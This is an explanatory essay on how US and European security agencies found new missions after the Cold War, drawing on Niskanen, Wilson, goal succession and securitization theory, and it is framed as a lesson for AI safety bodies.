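# How security agencies sought new missions after the Cold War, and what it suggests about AI safety bodies

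## What did security agencies lose when the Cold War ended?

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union and their respective allies. It began in the late 1940s and ended when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. For more than forty years, Western governments prepared for war with the Soviet Union, spied on it and hunted its spies, and they built or enlarged big institutions to do so. The Soviet threat then disappeared in about two years, but most of the institutions remained. During the 1990s they took up drug trafficking, terrorism, the spread of nuclear weapons, foreign economic competition and military operations far from the old front line. People have argued since then about how much of this work was necessary and how much just kept staff busy. This history is also relevant to the public bodies that governments have set up since 2023 to test advanced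 AI and prevent serious harm from it, because they too were created in response to one danger.

### The institutions and their target

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which Congress created in 1947, collects and analyses information about foreign countries and carries out covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications. These two agencies, the office that runs the spy satellites, the military's own intelligence arm and several smaller units make up the US intelligence community, which cost around $30 billion a year in the early 1990s. Much of that money went on the Soviet Union. In the New York Times report *C.I.A. Casting About for New Missions*, Sciolino (1992) found few if any CIA officials who still thought the agencies needed to spend 60 percent of their resources on the Soviet threat.

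Some of the agencies' Cold War work had no other use. Field Station Berlin eavesdropped on the armies of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. Jeffrey Richelson, who wrote several books on American intelligence, told Sciolino that there was no real need for the station when there was "nothing more to listen to". Inside the United States, counterintelligence agents at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) focused on Soviet and East European spies. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) had sized its army and air force largely for a war against the Warsaw Pact in central Europe.

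The European services varied more. West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, grew out of an organisation the Americans had assembled after 1945 around Reinhard Gehlen, Hitler's chief of military intelligence on the eastern front, and its main targets were still East Germany and the Soviet bloc. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, also pursued Soviet spies, but it had been working against terrorism since the 1970s. NATO, by contrast, is an alliance, which twelve countries founded in 1949 and which had sixteen members by 1990. Its members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and they made that promise with a Soviet attack in mind.

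A *founding threat* is the danger that led governments to create an agency, or that later brought in most of its money. For NATO it was a Soviet attack on western Europe. Britain set up MI5 in 1909 to catch German spies, so the Soviet threat meets only the second part of the definition there. Accounts of the CIA's origins differ. The Los Angeles Times' *The Smart Way to Redo Intelligence* places the agency's charter beside the warnings about Moscow that the diplomat George Kennan was sending at about the same time. But Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director of central intelligence, told Sciolino that the work in 1947 was not yet "us-versus-them" and dealt with immediate questions, such as where to find scarce resources or how to govern a liberated country. In either account, the Soviet Union soon came to justify most of the agency's budget.

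A *mission* is a task that people expect an agency to perform, such as counting Soviet missiles. A *mandate* is the legal or political authority under which the agency acts. The CIA's mandate came from the National Security Act of 1947. The act does not mention the Soviet Union, and it let the president's National Security Council give the agency further intelligence duties as the council saw fit. So the CIA could lose its largest mission without losing any of its legal authority.

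### From the Berlin Wall to the Soviet dissolution

East Germany opened the Berlin Wall on 9 November 1989, and communist governments across eastern Europe fell within weeks. Germany united on 3 October 1990 and stayed in NATO. Unification ended the East German state, which had been the BND's nearest target. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe. The Warsaw Pact dissolved itself on 1 July 1991. In August hard-liners in Moscow tried and failed to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and the republics then left one by one. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December 1991, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist the next day.

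Hardly anyone in the agencies had expected the Cold War to end. Robert Gates had joined the CIA in 1966 as an analyst of Soviet affairs, and President George H. W. Bush nominated him in 1991 to run it. At his hearing that September, Gates (1991) admitted in *Opening Statement for Testimony Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* that he would not have predicted the change five years earlier. He also said that some danger remained, because the Soviet Union was "verging on economic collapse" but still had nearly 30,000 nuclear warheads, the most powerful of which were still aimed at the United States.

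Security agencies first lost the routine work of the rivalry. By early 1992, officers of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, were touring the CIA and the FBI on visitors' badges, and the KGB had given the American ambassador wiring diagrams for the listening devices in his new embassy. The American agencies also lost a way of deciding what mattered. For most of four decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Post-Cold War CIA Fighting for Its Future*, they had seen Soviet communism behind hostile powers from Asia to Latin America. A civil war in Angola was important because Moscow backed one side, so when the rivalry ended, American intelligence officers needed a new reason to follow Angola.

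### The peace dividend

Politicians expected a *peace dividend*, money that governments could take out of defence and spend on something else now that the danger had shrunk. William Colby, who had run the CIA in the 1970s, argued in a thirty-second television commercial for halving military spending and putting the money into schools, health care and the economy. Bill Clinton's economic plan for the 1992 election included a cut of $1.5 billion a year in intelligence spending over five years. Bush was more protective of intelligence. Gates said in Time's interview *We See a World of More, Not Fewer, Mysteries* that when the president and the defence secretary proposed a further $50 billion in defence cuts, they took none of it from intelligence.

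The peace dividend was slow to arrive after it was announced, because the agencies still had the equipment they had already bought. Satellites, which took the largest part of the intelligence budget, are the best example. A congressional source complained to the Los Angeles Times that every satellite in orbit had been meant for the Soviet Union, that some designed to last two years were still up after six, and that the agencies wanted to build every planned replacement on schedule anyway. Gates replied that if the country gave up a unique satellite system, it would need a decade to regain the capability. The two positions don't really conflict, because the source was talking about spare satellites, while Gates was worried about a decision that nobody could reverse in time for the next crisis.

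Analysts were also hard to reassign. "It's not an on-and-off switch," George Kolt, who ran the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, told Sciolino. He said a manager could not ask someone to research Uzbekistan today and Latvia tomorrow. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the agency planned to shrink its staff by 15 percent through attrition, without layoffs or early retirement. Attrition is a gentle way to cut staff, but it does little to change an agency's direction, since the people who leave are not necessarily the ones whose subject has disappeared.

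The FBI moved faster. By February 1992 it had reassigned more than 300 counterintelligence agents to drug trafficking and domestic problems, and in mid-1993 Time magazine put the number of transfers during 1992 at 425. The FBI could probably do this quickly because an agent who can follow a Soviet diplomat can also follow a drug dealer. Bases were somewhere in between. American airfields in Germany were still usable after East Germany ceased to exist, and planes bound for the Gulf War of 1991 used several of them.

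The CIA's work changed quickly. In the spring of 1992, about a third of the analysts in the old Soviet office were studying military questions, down from nearly two-thirds in 1988, according to Broder's profile of Gates in *Mysteries & Secrets*. A year later, *Time* reported that the CIA spent less than 15 percent of its budget on the former Soviet republics, which had once taken up most of it. But the magazine also found "more rearranging than cutting". The CIA moved most of the money it took from Soviet work to other targets.

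### Calls for abolition, and the reply

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, thought that rearranging was not enough. In May 1991, seven months before the Soviet Union dissolved, Moynihan (1991) wrote in the New York Times, in *Do We Still Need the C.I.A.?*, that he already had a bill before Congress to put the Secretary of State in charge of intelligence, though he doubted that a broad reassessment would follow. He reintroduced the idea in later Congresses. The best-known version, Moynihan's *Abolition of the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1995*, dates from 4 January 1995. It would have transferred all the functions, powers and duties of the CIA and its director to the Secretary of State within two years of taking effect, and required the Secretary to send Congress a plan within the first year.

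The January bill would have abolished the CIA and moved all its work to the State Department, without cutting a budget, closing an overseas station or ending an operation. Speaking in the Senate that May, Moynihan (1995), in *Nomination of John M. Deutch*, described his bills a little differently, as returning the CIA's parts to the departments of State and Defense. His precedent was the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime spy agency, which the government had broken up and parcelled out at the end of the Second World War. He added that he had hoped to start a debate. Congress never passed any version.

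Moynihan complained that the CIA was a Cold War relic and that it had been bad at its job even during the Cold War. He seems to have felt the second complaint more strongly, and he liked to recall that three years before the Wall came down the agency had reported a higher output per person in East Germany than in West Germany. An agency can answer that complaint by promising reform, but to answer the charge that it is obsolete, it has to show that there is still something for it to do.

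Gates told the Senate in September 1991 that American intelligence agencies must change, and do so visibly, or face "growing sentiment for their dismantlement". In December, by then in office, he warned intelligence officials that Congress would make the changes and cuts if he did not. In February 1992 he gathered his 80 most senior managers at a training site in Virginia, where the organisers had stuck a line of tape around the room, marked from 0 for no change to 5 for tearing the agency down and rebuilding it. Broder reports that half of the managers stood at 4 or above and that Gates stood near 4.4. After two days of argument, they had reached no specific agreement.

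By the end of 1992 Bush had lost the election and Gates would soon leave office. On 18 December Walters and Gates spoke at a ceremony for a piece of the Berlin Wall that the CIA had installed in its grounds (*Dedicating the Berlin Wall Monument*, 1992). In the same weeks Gates argued publicly against further cuts. He said in Los Angeles that another round like the last one would leave the agencies unable to keep up global coverage and watch many situations at once. In Dallas he said that the United States had fought five major wars in the century, none of them against the Soviet Union and three of them against much smaller and poorer countries: Korea, Vietnam and Iraq.

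This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Korea and Vietnam are odd examples of danger without a Soviet threat. Washington fought in both largely to contain communism, and the Soviet Union armed the other side. That leaves Iraq as the only other example. The Los Angeles Times called the speech "startling revisionism", coming from a service that had seen Soviet involvement nearly everywhere. Gates had a stronger case when he talked about loose warheads and the spread of nuclear weapons, which did not depend on rewriting the past. Bush backed him to the end. "We need more intelligence, not less," Bush (1993) told the staff in *Remarks to Central Intelligence Agency Employees in Langley, Virginia* on 8 January, twelve days before both men left office.

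### Three explanations for survival

The CIA survived, and so did the NSA, the BND, MI5 and NATO. Why they did is harder to say.

Moynihan thought agencies were looking after themselves, and he called their new tasks "organizational maintenance". The more general term is *mission-seeking*, an agency's own effort to obtain new tasks to keep its budget, staff or powers. Suppose a Berlin listening post has nothing left to hear. Its manager would be mission-seeking if they proposed eavesdropping on drug traffickers mainly to keep the post open, but not if they did the same work because the White House ordered it. There is some evidence against the simplest form of Moynihan's view. Gates flatly refused to have the CIA spy on foreign companies to benefit American ones, though several politicians and businessmen wanted him to. An agency desperate for any work would presumably have accepted.

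Officials preferred to say that the dangers had changed. James Woolsey, Gates's successor, said the West had "slain a large dragon" and now lived in a jungle full of poisonous snakes. John Helgerson, the CIA's head of analysis, told Sciolino that finding a mission was a "non-problem", since he could assign the whole agency to weapons proliferation and narcotics and still not solve either. An agency looking for a new mission would say the same thing, so the claim needs checking against what the new threats actually did.

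Politicians may also simply have assigned the agencies new work. In *National Security Review 29, Intelligence Capabilities, 1992-2005*, Bush (1991) ordered a review on 15 November 1991 of what intelligence should do until 2005, and asked whether the country needed more intelligence on the environment, scarce water and global health. This looks like assignment from above, but two months earlier Gates had told senators at his confirmation hearing that he would recommend exactly such a review to the president.

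## Why might an agency outlast the threat it was built for?

Bush's 1991 review could be read as a sign either that agencies were assigned new missions or that they sought them. Knowing how agencies usually behave when they lose their purpose helps to distinguish the two. Scholars had debated that question since the 1950s, mostly without the Cold War in mind, and their theories lead to different predictions for 1991.

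### How often agencies close

The survival of the CIA would need little explanation if government agencies hardly ever closed. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the American political scientist Herbert Kaufman checked how often they do. He listed the agencies that existed inside the US executive departments in 1923 and found that only 27 of them, about 15 percent, had gone by 1973.

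Kaufman's method made survival look more common than it was. An agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears on neither of his lists, so he did not count its closure. Lewis (2002) made this criticism in *The Politics of Agency Termination* and added that agencies inside cabinet departments may be safer than independent ones. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) point out in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* that Kaufman admitted his sample leaned heavily towards continuity, and that many of his agencies carried out core functions of the state.

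Lewis instead tracked the agencies that the US government founded between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory, multilateral and research bodies. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the end of 1997 (59 percent, though his paper prints 62). Glor (2013), who compared studies of many kinds of organisation, found higher average death rates among American federal organisations than among private companies.

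How often agencies die depends a lot on what counts as a death. Lewis counted an agency as dead if it lost its name, its place in the government and its old set of functions, even if some of its staff and work carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created a new board in the Department of Transportation to do the remaining work. By Lewis's standard, Moynihan's bill would probably have killed the CIA.

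Lewis also estimated that an agency's risk of termination was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president at its founding, and more than three times as high after control of government had switched completely from one party to the other. Agencies that Congress had created by law ran about half the risk of those that the executive had set up by order. Both factors favored the CIA. It was created by law in 1947 under a Democratic president and a Republican Congress, and the same combination was in office when Moynihan introduced his bill in January 1995. The NSA had less protection, because President Truman had set it up by a secret memorandum in 1952, but it survived too.

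None of Lewis's variables measures whether the problem an agency was created to address had gone away. Boin and colleagues come closer with their study of 63 bodies that Franklin Roosevelt's government created between 1933 and 1936, during the Depression. More than half closed within 12 years, though sixteen still existed in 2007. The eight relief organisations, which had the closest ties to the emergency, lasted 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the others. Democrats held both the presidency and Congress when 83 percent of the closures happened, so hostile successors can't explain most of them. Many of these bodies probably closed because the emergency had passed, though eight relief organisations are a small group.

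Other agencies have outlived their purpose by decades. The government created the Federal Helium Reserve in the 1920s to supply a fleet of airships, and Congress did not vote to end it until 1995. The theories below are possible explanations for why this happens.

### The bureau that wants a bigger budget

The economist William Niskanen worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968) proposed a model of how officials behave. He expanded the model in his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, which Miller and Moe call the most influential work behind the view that bureaucracy causes government to grow too large.

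Niskanen assumed that the head of a bureau tries to get the largest possible budget. He argued that salary, reputation, power and patronage rise with the budget, and that even a public-spirited official needs money to change anything. He also assumed that a bureau offers its sponsor, usually a legislature, a whole year's output for a whole year's budget instead of selling its work by the unit, and that the sponsor can only accept or reject the offer.

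The bureau also knows its own costs, which the legislature that funds it does not. David Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* explains that officials could exploit this by finding the largest output that costs just less than it is worth to the legislature, then exaggerating the cost of producing anything smaller.

A worked example makes the effect of a receding threat easier to see. Suppose that the sponsor will pay at most B = aQ − Q² for Q units of output, which might be reports on Soviet missiles. The number a is roughly what the first report is worth to the sponsor, so it rises and falls with the sponsor's worry about the threat, and each further report is worth a little less than the one before. Producing the reports costs C = 20Q + Q². The bureau expands until its budget only just covers its costs, so:

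aQ − Q² = 20Q + Q², which gives Q = (a − 20)/2.

The table below shows the bureau at different values of *a*. The last column shows what a sponsor would spend if it knew the true costs, paid only those costs, and stopped buying reports when the next one would cost more than it was worth.

| Situation | a | Output | Budget | Spending by an informed sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding threat at full strength | 100 | 40 | 2,400 | 800 |
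| Threat recedes | 60 | 20 | 800 | 300 |
| New mission added | 80 | 30 | 1,500 | 525 |

When demand (a) falls by 40 percent, from 100 to 60, the budget falls by two-thirds (from 2,400 to 800) because it equals (a² − 400)/4. A new mission that recovers half of the lost demand restores 700 of the lost 1,600. If a fell to 20, the bureau would have no output and no budget.

The head of this bureau has a strong reason to persuade the sponsor that it needs more of the bureau's output. Niskanen expected officials to spend "a significant part of their time on various promotional activities", and to describe their output as a public need or a military requirement that the country must meet at any cost. He thought their suppliers would help, because companies and workers with few other customers also gain from a large bureau. He suggested that the main interest in continuing a bureau "(or a war)" would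 come from the bureau and its suppliers. If he was right, we would expect agency heads in 1991 to start lobbying for new tasks at once, with their contractors' help, and to accept almost any task that Congress would pay for.

Several of the model's assumptions don't hold well. *Inefficiency of Bureaucracy* (2003) explains that politicians in the model have little incentive to look for efficiency and little ability to tell whether a budget is too high. But real legislatures have committees and staff, and they can ask a rival agency what a job ought to cost. The model's result depends heavily on the sponsor's ignorance. The last column of the table shows that, at full threat, an informed sponsor would spend only a third of what the bureau gets.

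Conybeare objects in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that Niskanen's result requires perfect price discrimination, meaning that the bureau can charge its sponsor the most the sponsor would pay for each unit. Niskanen seems to have seen part of the problem. According to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), he starts his 1971 book with passive sponsors and later lets them pursue their own interests.

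The model also leaves out time, as Niskanen acknowledged in 1968. In the example the budget drops from 2,400 to 800 at once, but a real agency still has satellites in orbit and analysts on the payroll. His assumption that agency heads seek larger budgets is harder to judge, but Gates's refusal to spy for American companies suggests that they may also care about other things.

### Why an agency might refuse work

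In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the American political scientist James Q. Wilson rejected the economists' idea that government agencies consistently maximise a single thing, as the blogger davekasten notes in an essay on the book. Wilson saw agencies as more muddled, with day-to-day tasks that often have no clear connection to their official goals.

According to The Regulatory Review's summary, Wilson divided the people in an agency into three levels. Operators do the front-line work, and their habits form the agency's culture. Managers stand between operators and the politics outside. Executives, at the top, guard the agency's turf, build political support and try to preserve its autonomy, meaning its freedom to work without rivals or outside interference.

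A new task can leave an executive who values autonomy worse off. It brings money, but it may also bring a rival agency, questions from another committee, work that the operators aren't trained for and don't respect, and scandal. Reason's *Getting Down to Details*, a review of Wilson's book, mentions his finding that the FBI, for example, was a reluctant participant in the war on drugs. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the bureau until 1972, had kept it out of drug enforcement, where agents would have faced constant offers of bribes.

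If Wilson is right, we would expect agencies in 1991 to have accepted new tasks that resembled their old ones and resisted the rest, even when the new tasks came with money. Gates's refusal to have the CIA steal secrets for companies fits this well, because the work would have raised awkward questions about which companies should get the secrets and exposed officers to risks that many of them had not signed up for. The FBI's quick move into drug work fits less neatly, though the bureau had shared responsibility for drug cases since 1982, so the work was no longer new by 1992.

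Wilson's theory is difficult to prove wrong, a weakness Niskanen's doesn't share. If an agency accepts a task, a researcher can say the task was close to its usual work, and if it refuses, that it was protecting its autonomy. To avoid this, the researcher would have to define the agency's usual work before looking at which tasks it accepted. An executive may also feign reluctance to get a bigger budget for the job.

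If operators' habits form the culture, an agency may also carry on as before without anyone choosing to. This *inertia* doesn't require ambitious leaders. The National Academies note that public agencies probably find it harder to adapt than companies do, citing Wilson and Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studied the failure of American intelligence to adapt to terrorism. Inertia can keep an agency going for a while after its purpose has gone, but it can't explain why the agency takes up something new.

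### What the polio charity did after the vaccine

The best-known case of an organisation that took up a new mission is a charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to what doctors diagnosed as polio, founded it in 1938. Its thousands of volunteers raised money for patients and for research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. The sociologist David Sills studied them in *The Volunteers* (1957). *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, published in e-Volunteerism, explains that by then the job was nearly done, and the foundation had to work out what to do with its volunteers' energy and devotion.

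On the day in April 1955 when the Salk polio vaccine was announced to be effective, reporters asked Basil O'Connor, the foundation's president, what the foundation would do next. According to an interview in Columbia University's oral history collection, he called mental health the greatest single problem facing Americans and said the foundation was considering it. The foundation chose arthritis and birth defects instead. The interviewee, who had urged O'Connor to choose mental health, never learned why. In a late-1950s newspaper report in Utah Digital Newspapers, the foundation's leaders described it as an organised force that could take on new health problems as they arose. They also promised to keep helping polio patients for as long as they needed care.

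*Goal succession* occurs when an organisation adopts a new goal once it has achieved the old one or the old one has become obsolete. The foundation's leaders already had a national network of volunteers and a talent for fundraising, and they looked for a new disease to use them on. The volunteers were what the political scientist Celeste Wallander later called a general asset, one that can serve many purposes. An iron lung, by contrast, is a specific asset, with hardly any use outside diseases that stop people breathing.

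The foundation first broadened its mission and lost donations, volunteers and public support, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission*. It recovered after it narrowed the mission to birth defects, and still exists as the March of Dimes. Donors seem to have been willing to move from one specific cause to another, but uninterested in a general mission to improve health.

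Something similar can happen in government, although politicians have to agree to it. The Federal Energy Administration began in late 1973 as a response to the Arab oil embargo. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) describes how officials had expected it to regulate oil and gas for a couple of years, until the crisis passed. The agency outlasted the embargo because the government had taken up the larger aim of making the United States independent of foreign fuel, which it could pursue more or less for ever. The agency's work continued even after Congress folded it into the new Department of Energy in 1977, although in Lewis's terms the agency itself had died.

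If intelligence agencies behaved like the polio charity, we would expect their leaders in 1991 to have considered several missions before choosing any, and to have preferred those that suited their existing staff and equipment. Bush's broad review does look a bit like O'Connor thinking aloud about mental health. But the comparison is limited because an intelligence agency depends on a few politicians for both its money and its mandate, while a charity's donors can leave whenever they like and its board can choose any legal cause.

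### How a new threat wins acceptance

An agency can't survive by taking on a new threat unless others believe in that threat. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde use the term *securitization* for the process by which officials present an issue as an existential threat and win acceptance for extraordinary measures against it.

The idea goes back to *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), in which Wæver asked what makes something a security problem. Military danger is the classic case, but economic or political pressure could also destroy a state's independence, so the kind of danger can't be what defines one. He proposed treating the word "security" as a *speech act*, an utterance that performs an action, such as making a promise or naming a ship. An official who calls drug trafficking a matter of national security is claiming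 a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it.

In this early version, declaring an issue a matter of security is nearly enough to make it one. Wæver wrote that "power holders can always try to use the instrument of securitization" to gain control over an issue. The 1998 book gives listeners a larger role. Someone argues that a threat is urgent and existential, and a significant audience has to accept the argument. *WMD, WMD, WMD*, an article on the case for invading Iraq in 2003, points out that declaring and arguing are different kinds of act. A declaration works like a promise, which binds the speaker as soon as they make it, whereas an argument can fail to persuade its audience.

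Critics have complained that the theory doesn't specify who the audience is or how to tell when it has accepted a claim. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of this literature, recounts one attempt to fix the problem, again using the Iraq war. Paul Roe, a scholar of international security, distinguished moral support from formal support and found that the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win over the public but still got Parliament's agreement. For an agency that wants new work, formal support matters more, because a legislature can grant powers and money whether or not voters are frightened.

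Shepherd and Weldes list rogue states, loose nuclear weapons, organised crime and terrorism among the new threats that policy-makers claimed to recognise after the Cold War. If Buzan and colleagues are right, the ones that became missions should be those that officials described as threats to the nation's survival or independence, in front of an audience with the power to act, and the laws and budgets should have come afterwards. The theory doesn't settle whether the danger was real. *Threat inflation*, which means describing a danger as greater than the available evidence supports, is a separate charge, since an official can also win emergency powers by describing a grave danger accurately. The theory also doesn't settle who benefits, since the official describing the threat could be a president or an agency head with a shrinking budget.

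Didier Bigo, a French political scientist, thinks that this approach pays too much attention to speeches. He thinks security comes mostly from the routine work of professionals such as police officers, intelligence officers and customs officials, who compete for budgets and missions. Their success against spies and terrorists gives them authority, which they carry over to other targets, especially migrants. Once border guards and intelligence services share databases and profiling methods, migration starts to look like part of the same problem as terrorism, even if no minister has declared an emergency. Bigo said the professionals involved included military and intelligence people looking for a post-Cold War role. Balzacq and colleagues (2010) also find the speech-act approach far too focused on discourse. Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, treats exception and routine as two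 logics that the field could combine. Boswell found that the terrorist threat after September 2001 changed the politics and practice of European migration control surprisingly little. This is some evidence against Bigo, since it was an ideal time for security professionals to extend their authority to migration.

### Signs that separate the explanations

An agency that began working against drug trafficking in 1992 might have been seeking a mission, obeying politicians, responding to a worse drug problem or relabelling what it already did. A historian can look up four things that help tell these explanations apart, although none is conclusive.

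The date of the first proposal is often a misleading sign of whether an agency sought a new mission, because the agency can suggest an idea in private and let a politician announce it, though Gates suggested the 1991 review in public. Resistance to the mission is usually better evidence, because an agency head has good reason to hide eagerness for work and less reason to fake a refusal, unless they are bargaining over money.

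The old work matters because an agency that responds to changes in the world should give up a task as the danger behind it shrinks. But officials may have a good reason to keep some of that work, as Gates did because Soviet warheads remained.

Budgets are the easiest of the four to check but probably also the easiest to misread. In the worked example, a new mission raises the budget from 800 to 1,500 whether the new danger is real or the bureau has merely persuaded its sponsor that it is. It is therefore more useful to check whether the budget later rose and fell with the danger. The table shows what we would expect to find if each explanation were the main one, though a real case may well combine two or three.

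| Sign | Mission-seeking | Political demand | Real change in threats | Inertia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the task first? | The agency's leaders, perhaps with their suppliers | A president, minister or legislator | Several people independently, after events that outsiders could check | Nobody; the agency gave existing work a new label |
| Did the agency drop old work? | Only if it could keep the staff and money | Where politicians ordered it | Yes, roughly as the old danger shrank | Hardly any |
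| Did the agency resist? | No, it lobbied for the task | Often, if the task threatened its autonomy | Little, apart from disputes over who should lead | Yes, mostly by delay |
| Did money follow? | Yes, and the agency defended it even if the danger faded | Yes, often with conditions attached | Yes, and it later rose and fell with the danger | Little new money; old budgets carried on |

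## How did American intelligence revise its list of threats?

On 15 November 1991, three days after Gates became CIA director, President Bush signed the review that Gates had promised senators. He addressed the White House's *National Security Review 29* (1991) to twenty officials. They included obvious customers for intelligence, such as the secretaries of state and defence, and less obvious ones, such as the secretary of agriculture and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency.

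### How the review worked

Bush gave the departments until mid-January 1992 to work out what intelligence they would need up to 2005. He wanted only broad categories at this stage. He also told them to keep their own intelligence units out of this phase, so that the people who used intelligence, rather than those who produced it, would write the list.

A committee of the departments' second-ranking officials then had a month to merge the answers and rank them. After the president approved the ranking, Gates had to compare it with what the agencies were already doing and look for gaps and for money that could be moved. His proposals, including a revised budget, were due on 20 March.

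Bush wrote that terrorism, narcotics, weapons proliferation and economic intelligence had already become more important in recent years. He also mentioned foreign research, AIDS, and the more unusual subjects of the environment, water and health. Although the document invited twenty officials to request information, Bush worried that the agencies would spread themselves too thin to meet even their highest priorities. He also told the officials to name any information they could do without.

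The push for the review came from Gates, the head of the agency. Frank Murkowski, the senior Republican on the Senate intelligence committee, later praised him for having "persuaded our President" to order it. But Gates didn't control the other departments' answers, and if he had only wanted more work for his agency, he could have found a safer way to get it than asking them what they no longer needed.

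### What the departments asked for

Gates reported the results to a joint hearing of the House and Senate intelligence committees on 1 April 1992 (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *S. 2198 and S. 421 to Reorganize the United States Intelligence Community*, 1993). The departments still worried most about the former Soviet Union, because of its nuclear weapons and its unstable politics and economy. Proliferation, narcotics and terrorism were also among the highest priorities. The departments added requests about the environment, natural resources and health, and Gates said intelligence now had a wider range of customers than ever.

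Two weeks later Gates told the Economic Club of Detroit that about 40 percent of the requirements were economic. Lardner (1992) reported in *U.S. Demands for Economic Intelligence Up Sharply, Gates Says* that turmoil in the former Soviet republics, proliferation, terrorism and drugs still had higher priority. The 40 percent is a share of requests, so it is a poor guide to how much effort the agencies would put into economics. It also depends on whom Bush had asked, and at least six of the twenty officials dealt largely with economic matters, including the secretaries of the treasury, commerce and agriculture and the trade representative. In the same speech Gates again ruled out economic espionage.

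Stanley Kober, a scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, thought Bush should have asked each department which intelligence it wanted enough to pay for out of its existing budget. Kober (1992) argued in *The CIA as Economic Spy* that people don't cut back on something they get free. The Department of Commerce, for example, would lose nothing by asking for reports on foreign semiconductors, because the money would come out of the intelligence budget.

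The budget request offers some support for this, because the review changed what the agencies planned to work on but didn't reduce the amount they asked for. Dave McCurdy, who chaired the House intelligence committee, said at the April hearing that he understood the revised request to be for the same total as January's, though the agencies would spend it differently. That total was more than Congress had provided the year before.

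But a warning about stolen warheads benefits every department, so under Kober's remedy each would have a reason to let another pay for it. A simpler test would have been to fix the total and ask the departments what they would give up for each new item. Bush's question about unneeded information was a partial version of this test, but a department that gave up a report got nothing in return.

Gates used the April hearing to deny that his agencies were "searching eagerly for new missions". He said that the Soviet Union had taken 58 percent of the intelligence community's resources in 1980 and 50 percent in 1990, and that the former Soviet republics would take 34 percent under the new plan. These figures only partly support his denial. The agencies were already moving away from Soviet work before the collapse, but they moved much faster after it, cutting the Soviet share by 16 points in about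 three years, compared with 8 points in the previous ten.

### Terrorism, drugs, proliferation and organised crime

The CIA's special centres also suggest that much of the new work had begun earlier. The agency opened its Counterterrorist Center in 1986, after a series of hijackings and airport attacks in 1985. It opened a centre for narcotics in 1989 and one for weapons proliferation in 1991. All three opened before the Soviet Union dissolved, although the Soviet threat was clearly shrinking by 1991.

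Congress later set up a commission on the future of intelligence, led by Les Aspin and, after his death, by Harold Brown, both former defence secretaries. The Aspin-Brown Commission's 1996 chapter *The Role of Intelligence* described what these missions involved. On terrorism, the agencies mainly looked for threats to Americans and American buildings abroad, and often warned other governments about attacks on their territory. The attacks of 1985 came before the new centre was set up, so in this case the agency was reacting to events that anyone could see.

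To fight the drug trade, the agencies tried to find shipments before they reached the United States and helped other governments shut down production. Politicians moved first on this mission, since President Reagan had declared drug trafficking a threat to national security in 1986. It was the only one of these missions that caused much controversy among the commission's witnesses. Some said that CIA officers who recruited informants in the drug trade were duplicating the work of the Drug Enforcement Administration, and that the informants' crimes could taint the CIA. The commission thought the CIA should continue anyway.

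It is harder to say what led American intelligence to focus on proliferation. After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than Western intelligence had believed, which was good evidence of a real danger. Dennis DeConcini, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee from 1993, credited Congress with creating the CIA's proliferation centre, and complained that the agency had been spending a lot on the subject with very little to show for it. If he was right, the CIA was already working on proliferation, and Congress pushed it to do better.

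The work on organised crime covered people-smuggling, counterfeit dollars, frauds against American banks and the influence of criminals on foreign governments. The CIA seems to have taken up this work before the president asked for it. It added organised crime to the work of its narcotics centre in 1994, and President Clinton signed a directive calling international crime a national security threat in 1995. The dates are weak evidence, because presidents often ask for work long before they sign a directive.

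### Woolsey's dragon and snakes

James Woolsey made his remark about the dragon and the snakes on 2 February 1993, at his confirmation hearing before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. He said that during the Cold War probably well over half of the top ten intelligence priorities had been about the Soviet Union in some way, and that "in many ways the dragon was easier to keep track of". The snakes he listed included proliferation, ethnic hatred, drugs, terrorism, dependence on Middle Eastern oil, and new economic and environmental problems.

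Woolsey admitted that the risk of a single catastrophic threat had fallen substantially, so it would be unfair to accuse him of simple threat inflation. He argued that serious threats had become more numerous and more complicated. That may well have been true, but it doesn't show that the total danger had stayed the same, or that monitoring it should cost as much as before. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Woolsey Cites Dangers in Economic Espionage* (1993), he repeatedly argued that the country's need for intelligence had not declined. Clinton had campaigned on cutting the intelligence budget, and Woolsey wouldn't commit to a figure.

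Before Woolsey spoke, Senator Howard Metzenbaum asked whether he, as the new director, would concentrate on real threats or "seek new missions to justify old budgets". But Woolsey was a lawyer and arms negotiator who had never worked at the CIA, so his testimony isn't very good evidence of what the agency itself wanted.

The senators were at least as keen on new missions as Woolsey was. John Glenn said the CIA had to watch environmental change and drug smuggling, among other things, and that he had wanted a bigger intelligence budget the year before. Bob Kerrey told Woolsey to separate the problems that threatened the United States from those that were merely troubling. He then suggested that the agencies' information could help researchers studying climate change and health. Slade Gorton remarked that his colleagues seemed to expect a far better job with much less money.

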